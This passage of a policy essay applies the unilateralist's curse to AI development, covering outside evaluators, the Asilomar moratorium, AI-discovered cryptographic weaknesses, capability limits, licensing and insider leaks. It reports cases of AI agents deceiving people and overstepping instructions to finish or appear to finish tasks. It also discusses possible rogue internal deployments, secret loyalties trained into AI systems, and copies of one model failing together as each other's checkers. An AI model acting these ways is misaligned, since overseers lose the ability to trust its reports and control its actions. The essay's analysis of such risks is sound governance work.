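People within the companies disagree too. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem of controlling the strongest models was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. People who choose to talk to reporters are unlikely to be typical of the staff, so the interviews show that employees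 disagree but not how many hold each view. Given this disagreement, "Anthropic's estimate" or "OpenAI's estimate" is usually the estimate of whoever makes the decision.

The experts whose estimates cluster between 10% and 25% have been reading and arguing with one another for years, so their estimates are not independent. They also have little data to check their answers against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Averaging the experts' percentages is therefore much less useful than pooling the evidence behind them, because several of the estimates may rest on the same weak argument.

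### Who gets a vote

A vote among the organisations able to build AGI includes only those that thought it worth trying. Suppose twenty organisations consider a project whose true value to the world is −1, and only those that judge it worthwhile develop the ability to carry it out. On the model's usual assumptions, about three will do so. If those three then vote on whether to go ahead, still relying on their original estimates, they will approve the project unanimously, even though a vote of all twenty would have rejected it by seventeen to three.

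Real developers don't necessarily have low estimates of the risk. Amodei, who runs one of the leading companies, has an estimate as high as Hinton's. Coxon's explanation was that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly", and so feel they must build the technology themselves. Such people may be well calibrated about the danger and still overrate the benefit of their own participation, and if every voter makes that mistake, the vote won't correct it. Resignations make the selection stronger, since a ballot of Anthropic's staff after Coxon left would have had one fewer voter who favoured stopping.

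Bostrom and colleagues discuss two reasons for letting more people vote on the step. One is accuracy, which would favour including anyone competent to judge it, and the other is fairness to the people it affects. In their example, two of the three agents able to act support the step, but nearly all of the millions of people who would live with the result think it would do more harm than good.

Adding outsiders can make the group's judgment much more accurate when the original voters share a bias. If five unbiased outsiders join the five developers who each overvalue the step by 1, and the group acts on the average of all ten estimates, weighted equally, it takes the bad step 6% of the time instead of 50%. Outsiders usually know less, but even if their errors were twice as large as the developers', the rate would be only 16%. These results depend on the outsiders not sharing the bias. Adding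 people with a bias of their own, such as investors in the same companies, might not help.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider excluding some agents from the vote. In their example, five nations can each cool the planet, and four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up its own freedom.

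In the model, if four developers abide by the vote and the fifth acts whenever its own estimate is positive, the chance of the bad step rises from 3% to 17%. Excluding the fifth from the vote doesn't lower this figure, because it acts anyway when its estimate is positive, and when its estimate is negative the step needs the support of three of the other four, with or without its vote. The argument for exclusion therefore rests on fairness and on giving the fifth developer a reason to join, since a vote is worth something only if the others can withhold it.

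### One evaluator for several developers

Consulting an outside evaluator is a more practical way to bring in another judgment than holding a public vote. In February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR read its models' unedited reasoning and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made one hard to shut down.

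Companies also told METR in confidence about incidents involving their agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. An evaluator with access to four developers can tell whether one developer has made a mistake in training or the whole industry has the same problem, while a developer that sees this behavior only in its own models can't.

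The evaluator's judgment also reduces the curse, even if every developer remains free to act alone. Suppose each of the five developers gives equal weight to its own estimate and an evaluator's, and the evaluator is as accurate as they are, with independent errors. If they all use the same evaluator, the chance that someone takes the bad step falls from 58% to 24%. If each uses a different one, it falls only to 34%, because the group has five chances of getting a lenient evaluator. An overcautious shared evaluator would hold back all the developers at once, but in this example the group still misses a good step less than 1% of the time.

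METR's access has since expanded. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto METR's reviews under the earlier terms, though it made no redactions to that one. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't block their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions.

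Those redactions limit how much other developers can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. A rival can therefore take METR's word for the conclusions but can't check the reasoning behind them. METR added that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

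On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar work by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company and may publicly explain the limits of their work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

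Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the terms fell well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Access limits matter for pooling judgments because an employee who has doubts often knows which question the evaluator has failed to ask. OpenAI replied that evaluators can request conversations with more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements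 over time.

METR now works inside two direct competitors, which is unusual, but so far it has avoided the comparisons this makes possible. In its report on the four companies, METR tried not to invite striking comparisons between them, and it let any company withdraw silently partway through. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. The Future of Life Institute does rank developers, but without that kind of access. METR is therefore best placed to tell a developer's board that the company's safeguards are worse than a competitor's, but it has a reason not to say so in public.

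Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that an industry standard for evaluators overlooks recent employment and pending job offers, and can't stop an evaluator from softening its findings in the hope of being invited back.

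In the model, if all five developers overvalue a step by 1 and consult nobody, someone takes the bad step 97% of the time. Consulting one unbiased evaluator lowers this to 55%, but an evaluator who shares their bias lowers it only to 83%. Some ties, however, would more likely make an evaluator too pessimistic than too lenient. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on evaluators for being close to the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI catastrophe. METR has also contradicted Anthropic when it mattered, for example over the threshold for automated research.

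### Pooling judgments inside one project

A single project could share evidence more fully than separate companies do. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep it from rivals, and a project with no rivals would have less reason to hide such evidence from its own researchers. Everyone with a say could then examine the same training records. Getting honest and varied opinions about those records would be harder.

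Anthropic has tried something like this on a small scale. In its February 2026 risk report, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and recommended that future surveys use a larger sample, different framing and a finer range of answers. A finer range is useful because a yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish an employee who sees no danger from one who thinks the danger is just below the threshold.

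A larger sample may help less than expected. Colleagues work with the same data and the same managers, and many own shares in the company. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, a developer that acts on the average of sixteen estimates takes the bad step 13% of the time, compared with 10% for five rival developers with a correlation of 0.5. Doubling the sample to thirty-two lowers the rate by less than half a percentage point, whereas lowering the correlation to 0.5 brings it below 9%.

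A merged project would therefore gain more from asking different kinds of people than from asking more of them. It could keep two or three research teams that test a model separately and write down their estimates before seeing one another's. It could also ask outside evaluators and former employees who left over safety. Staff could answer anonymously. The decision-maker could receive all the answers, with the reasons for the most pessimistic ones, because an average risk estimate of 5% might mean that everyone is slightly worried or that one person in twenty is certain of disaster.

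## Agreed restraint among separate developers

Separate developers can also agree to hold back, by promising one another not to take a step or by accepting a rule that covers them all. How much this achieves depends on who stays out. Suppose seven of the eight developers counted earlier promise not to take a harmful step (V* = −1). If the eighth stayed out for a reason unrelated to its estimate of the step's value, it takes the step 16% of the time, compared with 75% for the group when everyone was free to act. But if it stayed out because its estimate was the highest, the promise makes no difference, since the step still happens whenever the highest of the eight estimates is above zero, which is 75% of the time.

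The test for any such agreement is therefore whether it binds the party most inclined to go ahead.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some proposed experiments would have put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. Bostrom and colleagues cite this pause as a new procedure for lifting the curse.

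The moratorium held until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under guidelines that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments stayed off limits.

Any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory could have defected, since the methods were public and no law forbade the experiments. But the scientists most likely to do them first had signed the letter. Berg had already postponed his own tumour-virus experiment, and two other signers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped invent the technique. Defecting also offered little reward, because a scientist who wanted credit for such an experiment had to publish it, and colleagues who supported the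 moratorium would review the paper and the next grant application. Hardly any company had money at stake yet, and the delay lasted only seven months. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made its own version of the guidelines a condition of its grants.

The moratorium therefore passed the test among university scientists, but it could not have bound a government that wanted dangerous organisms. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while their government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons organisation that later used genetic engineering. Biopreparat did not need to publish its work and had no American grants that could be withdrawn.

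Like Biopreparat, AI developers can benefit from work they never publish. They also have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did. The experiments turned out to be much safer than many people had feared, so the moratorium may have prevented no harm. But the seven-month delay did little damage to biology, whereas an AI company that paused for that long could lose its lead.

### Two discoveries in cryptography

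In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had discovered using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

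The next findings did concern systems in use, and Anthropic treated them differently. In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

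*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had also reported unexpectedly fast progress to the government, though to a lesser extent. These conversations had been going on since the summer and stayed secret for months.

Either company could have published its finding alone, so this was a unilateralist situation, but neither had much reason to. Both rely on the encryption in question, and publishing an attack on it would have brought them some scientific credit, along with lawsuits and an angry government. As at Asilomar, the parties to the arrangement had little to gain by breaking it.

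The government then asked for a pause in research as well as silence. According to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused their AI cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States. Anthropic's pause began in October and Google's in November. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied. The agency was also considering longer-lasting rules that would require researchers to have security clearances for sensitive work, give the agency the first look at significant findings, and make companies limit their customers' ability to find cryptographic weaknesses.

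The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies, and that encryption earns trust by surviving attempts to break it. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

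### What two finders imply about a third

The two discoveries are themselves evidence for Goldwasser's view. Suppose that at first we know nothing about how easily a leading developer can find such a weakness, so every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If two developers look and one succeeds, the chance that a third equally able developer would succeed is 50%. If both succeed, it is 75%. (The general rule, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived, is to add one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts, then divide.)

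If we count Google as a third developer that looked and failed, the next one to look has a 60% chance of succeeding. If the three Chinese companies counted earlier look once they have equally capable models, the chance that at least one succeeds is then 89%. The similarity of the developers' methods offers little reassurance, because although it makes a discovery by two projects less surprising, it also makes a third project with the same methods more likely to make that discovery.

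The companies haven't revealed whether they found the same weaknesses. The overlap would help estimate how many exist, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If many are marked, the lake probably holds few fish. Suppose each company found four weaknesses. If three were on both lists, the total is probably about five (4 × 4 ÷ 3), and another developer would tend to find the same ones. If only one was on both lists, the total is more like sixteen, and most have yet to be found. Secrecy offers limited protection in either case, because other developers could find the same weaknesses in the first and new ones in the second.

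A third discovery might come soon. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic had its finding by October, a Chinese developer could be capable of the same work by January. British testers found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. With the same delay, open-weight models would be capable of this work between February and May. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems earlier. Many other organisations will take longer.

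Warning the public also tells rivals that current models can find such weaknesses and that the newer standards don't have them, which narrows the search. Even the appearance of secrecy attracts attention. Anthropic had privately shown several cryptographers a different set of results, about the lattice mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, recounts how the new Cryptography Incident Review Group then fed rumours of a disaster just by announcing that it existed and would make a statement. When Anthropic published the results at the end of November, the group found that none of them practically broke any standard in use. Because the reviewers didn't work for Anthropic, consulting them was a useful way to pool judgment before disclosure, but it was hard to keep quiet.

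The pause in research is harder to defend than the silence about methods. Its best justification is that undiscovered methods can't be stolen, and VandeHei reports that officials feared China might steal the companies' work. But a developer that stops looking also stops learning what an adversary may soon find. One of Reuters' sources complained that leading American companies were at a standstill just when attention had turned to weaknesses in old algorithms. The NSA isn't a neutral judge of the pause, because a code-breaking agency can exploit weaknesses that others don't know about. But it did warn the public to abandon the older methods, which makes those weaknesses less useful to its own code-breakers.

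The arrangement covers three American companies that already wanted to be careful, but the party most inclined to go ahead is probably a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group, which would use a weakness without announcing it. An agreement among AI companies binds neither. The faster switch to new standards protects people no matter who finds the weaknesses, and eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, backed it in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The restraint is most useful for giving people time to make that switch.

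### Limits on how capable a model may be

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed restraint on AI development as a whole. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, so they would keep companies separate but limit how far their systems could surpass people. The limits would change over time, and a developer could pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. In a comment on the essay, Downes (2026) dismissed this as a fancy way of having no limits. That is a fair worry, since the limits can always move. Still, a developer that had to prove its safeguards each time would go more slowly than one that did not have to.

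Shared limits require a shared measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next. If the words that really come next get a probability of 1/4 on average (using the geometric mean), the perplexity is 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely words. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss:

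loss = ln(perplexity)

A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a loss of 1.39, and lower is better. Developers measure perplexity after the initial training on text, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions.

Perplexity has some advantages over a limit on computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would miss. Perplexity would register those gains. OpenAI also published its own figures for 13 models, although Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of its position.

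Developers could reach a limit on pretraining loss quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the old rate, OpenAI would have taken four and a half years to reach a limit set 0.1 below its current loss. At the new rate it would take less than eight months, which leaves little time to build and demonstrate new safeguards.

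Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. The main problem is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage summarises the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), where a higher score on the capability index means a more capable model:

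| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement not to let loss fall below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Three of Anthropic's models also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

According to oaoage, Kaplan also warned that a developer can shift its measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. For example, a company close to the limit could leave out training text that resembles the test, which would make its model worse at predicting the test but no less capable at other work. A limit would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Because each company measures loss on its own private code, outsiders can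 compare how fast two companies' figures are falling but not the figures themselves.

Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of these at once. But the measures could give conflicting results, and the developer most eager to continue would emphasise whichever one put it below the limit.

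A common limit also disadvantages the leader, because competitors can catch up while it waits. When the limit rises, the developers may be closer together, and in the race models a smaller lead results in fewer precautions. Developers therefore have to use the wait to develop safety methods that they will keep using once the race resumes.

As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt the limits individually. The proposal does not yet bind anyone, and a company that thinks the dangers are exaggerated can decline. The safety policies that depend on competitors have the same weakness, but under this proposal a company could point to a public number when it accuses a rival of going too far.

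### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a broader agreement called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

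The two countries where all eight developers are based did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did two of the developers. The words "where appropriate" also let a signer that would rather avoid a test decide whether one is appropriate. The Paris Call therefore does not work as an agreement to hold back.

The alerts could still reduce the curse by making developers' estimates more accurate. Suppose five developers consider a step with V* = −1, and news of one another's accidents halves their errors. If all five receive the alerts, the chance that someone takes the step falls from 58% to 11%. If only two do, it falls to 43%. Signers would protect themselves better by sending alerts to non-signers too, although some details of an incident might help a rival or an attacker.

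### Licences and national borders

A licensing law can bind developers that never volunteered for restraint. It bars companies from training or releasing a model above some level of capability until a regulator approves it, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a new medicine. A licence required only for release would not cover training or internal use, so a law meant to prevent loss of control would have to cover those too.

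The effect depends on how many countries have such a law. Of the eight developers, five are American and three are Chinese. Suppose that each country's regulator is as accurate as one developer, makes independent errors and gives the same answer to every applicant. In the United States, someone wants to take the bad step 58% of the time and the regulator wrongly approves it 16% of the time, so it happens there 9% of the time. Combining the countries gives these results:

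| Rule | Someone takes the bad step (V* = −1) | Nobody takes the good step (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| No licences | 75% | Almost never |
| Licences in the United States only | 46% | 0.06% |
| Separate licences in both countries | 15% | 3% |
| Both regulators must approve every step | 2% | 29% |

Two separate regulators greatly reduce the risk, but either can still approve a step that affects the other's citizens. As Bostrom and colleagues warned, the unilateralist situation now arises among nations. If ten countries each had many developers eager to apply, at least one regulator would approve the bad step 82% of the time, so licensing would do little unless the regulators also agreed with one another. Requiring every regulator's approval would nearly eliminate the bad step, but it would create the spoiler case and block more than a quarter of good steps.

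The United States may already have something like a licence. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the formally voluntary federal review is stricter in practice than it looks. But companies and researchers can't challenge a secret standard, and other countries can't match it. China also couldn't know that American developers were holding back, so their restraint couldn't encourage China to do the same.

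Governments have trouble controlling knowledge even within their borders. According to Reuters, the United States tried in the 1990s to restrict the use and export of many advanced encryption programs, and failed. The proposed rules on AI cryptography could also hurt American companies that employ foreign experts, who might lose access to their own research if the government classified it. Training a frontier model takes far more equipment than writing an encryption program, so a licence for training would be easier to enforce than a ban on an idea. The licence would become harder to enforce as developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

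### Competition law and cheating

American and European competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like one. Safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that bidding on price would lead to dangerous work. Informal encouragement from officials generally doesn't protect companies either. A law requiring the restraint, or an explicit exemption for safety agreements, would protect them much better.

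Companies run less legal risk if each announces its own limits than if they agree on limits together. But separate limits are less reassuring, because a company can drop them without breaking a promise to its rivals.

Even a legal agreement has to deal with cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual argument for racing to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both do better if neither races than if both do. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but treating them as amounts illustrates how large a penalty an agreement would need. A country that cheats while the other complies gains 1, so the expected penalty must be greater than 1 to deter it. If inspectors catch only half of all cheating, the penalty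 must exceed 2.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this account of the race, partly because racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too. Suppose a race causes each country 1.5 in expected harm, whether one or both take part. A country that races alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if neither raced, so it no longer gains by cheating on a partner that complies. But a country that holds back while the other races gets −1.5, compared with 0.5 if it had raced too. A country therefore does better by holding back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will do the same. Inspections could provide that confidence even if nobody imposed a penalty.

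The evidence inspectors need depends on what developers have promised. A large training run is hard to hide completely because it requires thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A pause in cryptography research is much harder to check, because a company can use the same general model for permitted mathematics and forbidden code-breaking, and the two uses may differ by only a few prompts. For a limit on perplexity, a neutral evaluator could test every company's models on the same secret collection of text, which would make the figures comparable. The evaluator would still have to know that it had seen every model. METR's staff inside Anthropic might notice an undeclared model, but an agreement would need similar access at every developer able to break it, including those in China.

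## Unilateral action inside a single project

A merger seems to avoid the need for inspectors at every developer, because it leaves only one organisation to watch. In the unilateralist model, merging eight developers into one lowers the chance that someone takes a bad step (V* = −1) from 75% to 16%.

Some dangerous steps don't take a whole organisation, so counting organisations misses some of the actors who could take them. One employee can copy a model's weights or explain a training method to an outsider. A merger doesn't remove such people, and it may give more of them access to the best model. The head of the project could also use its systems for private ends, a partner could leave and start again elsewhere, and AI agents working inside the project could do things nobody asked for.

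### Two thousand people with access

Suppose 2,000 employees know a merged project's most important secrets, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ = 18%

If the same people worked at eight companies of 250 each, the chance of a leak somewhere would also be 18%. But each company would have only a 2.5% chance of a leak, and a leaker could give away only that company's secrets. In the merged project, any leak could expose everything the eight had learned. This difference matters less if they had all discovered much the same things.

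The Manhattan Project suggests that 1 in 10,000 may be too low. In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) count four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs: Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass, Theodore Hall and Oscar Seborer. Even if 10,000 people worked there during the war, which is probably too many, four spies would be one in 2,500. At that rate, the chance of a leak from a staff of 2,000 is 55%. The Soviet Union was then an American ally, and communism appealed to many young scientists, so a modern project might do better. But these are only the spies historians know about. The FBI learned about Seborer in 1955, after he had fled to the Soviet bloc, and the public learned about him in 2019.

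Hall was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. In October 1944, while on leave in New York, he found a Soviet contact and handed over a report on the laboratory and the science behind the bomb. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press article *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*, he wrote that he had worried about "the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. He was especially afraid that the United States might turn fascist.

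This is close to the unilateralist's curse as originally described. Hall acted on his own judgment of what served the common good, while nearly all his colleagues kept the same secrets. It is harder to settle whether he was mistaken, because nobody knows what the United States would have done with a longer monopoly.

Hall leaked because only one country would have the bomb. A single AGI project would give its staff the same reason to leak, so merging projects could raise each person's chance of leaking. If that chance rose from 1 to 3 in 10,000, the chance of at least one leak among 2,000 people would rise from 18% to 45%.

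Fuchs, a German physicist who had become a British citizen, fits the model less well, since he was a committed communist and may have been serving the Soviet Union as much as humanity. He volunteered in 1942 and passed on secrets until 1949. According to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he at first meant only to tell the Soviets that work on a bomb was under way, but they wanted more, and he ended up giving them the principle of the plutonium bomb's design. Hall, too, had expected only a brief contact, so both men went much further than they had first considered.

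The second spy at Los Alamos made a difference, unlike a second agent in the basic model. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, probably used Klaus Fuchs's information to confirm Theodore Hall's. Neither spy seems to have known about the other, and two matching accounts from independent sources are much easier to trust than a single stolen design, which might be a plant.

The Soviets still had to produce plutonium and build the bomb, and by one estimate Fuchs saved them only a year or two. A thief who steals a model's weights has far less left to do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. It also cites a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

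### One judgment at the top

The 16% figure for a single project assumes that its head is trying to do what is best for everyone. A head who wants power poses a different danger, which better information about the risks wouldn't reduce.

Forethought worries about secret loyalties, in which someone trains an AI system to serve one person or group while it appears to serve its users. It thinks these would probably be easier to install undetected in a single project, because fewer independent people would have the technical expertise to expose them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises a related argument by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that the leaders of AI projects present the greatest risk of secret loyalties, especially if they have replaced their employees with AI systems loyal to them. A few compromised systems could give rise to an entire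 AI workforce.

Employees who might expose a plot are a protection against it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that traditional coups require many conspirators, but a small group with very advanced AI might not need them. If a plot needed fifty people, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it, it would stay secret about 8% of the time. If AI agents did most of the work and the plot needed only three people, it would stay secret about 86% of the time.

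Rivals may be a weaker check than Forethought suggests, since today's companies can't inspect one another's internal models. But they can test released models, and their researchers know what to look for because they build similar systems. A merged project could invite outside evaluators to test its models, but they would need its permission and would have no comparable model to practise on.

If a government runs the project, the final judgment may belong to a president or prime minister. Officials who might have regulated private companies from outside would then be checking their own superiors' project.

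### A partner that leaves

Britain began serious work on an atomic bomb before the United States did, but soon fell behind. In July 1942 the minister responsible, John Anderson, told Winston Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset", and that Britain should merge its project with the American one while it still had something to contribute. Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed to merge the projects at Quebec in August 1943. Their agreement pooled the two countries' scientists and resources (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*). Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent.

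The merger didn't last. Roosevelt had told so few people about the agreement that Congress didn't learn of it until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). In August 1946 Congress passed a law that ended technical cooperation when it took effect the following January. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before. Congress acted partly because of a leak. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had spied for the Soviet Union in the Canadian part of the project, and the authorities arrested him in February 1946, while Congress was debating the bill.

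Senior British scientists drew up plans for a research establishment of their own as early as November 1944, while the joint project was still running. On 8 January 1947, a committee of British ministers decided to build a bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952 and became the third nuclear power. The merger had reduced two projects to one for about three years, and then Britain left with much more knowledge than it had brought.

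Ministers wanted the bomb mainly to keep Britain a great power, and because they feared the United States might withdraw from Europe. Their decision reflected a conflict of interests more than an honest misjudgment of the common good, so a vote among the partners would hardly have prevented it.

An AGI project with several member countries could break up in the same way. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sketches one with nine founding members, including the United States, Britain and Japan. To prevent any of them from leaving with a working model, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders. One method, secret sharing, splits a key so that, for example, any six of nine parts can restore it but five reveal nothing. This would protect stored weights, but the project has to assemble them to use the model, and the members' scientists would keep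 what they had learned. A country that left would still need enough chips to train its own model, and getting them might delay it more than any rule about the weights.

### Agents without a contract

The incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents can take steps their developers have not authorised. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that governments should treat such agents as they treat human insiders. In the paper, an insider has authorised access to something important and uses it in a way that can do harm, deliberately or not. Most existing rules refer to "a person" or to personnel, so they may not cover AI. The paper cautions that misbehaviour in artificial tests doesn't necessarily mean a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

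They call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. The harm may be the same, but the probabilities differ. Employees each have their own conscience, whereas two thousand copies of one model may all share the same flaw and fail together, like projects that rely on one method.

The usual precaution of having one worker check another is weaker when both are copies of the same model. If two people each have an independent 1% chance of approving something harmful, both will approve it one time in 10,000. For two copies of the same model, the chance that both approve it could be close to 1%. A model from another developer would be a better checker, but after a complete merger no other developer would have one as capable. The project could train a second model separately, but it would have to use different data and methods.

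### When everyone can say no

A joint project can also fail in the opposite way, known as the spoiler case, if too many people or countries can block a step. The Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over the use of an American weapon. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* records that Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson gave Britain's consent to using the bomb against Japan on 4 July 1945. The agreement also barred each country from telling anyone else about the project without the other's consent, but Hall and Fuchs had already told outsiders on their own.

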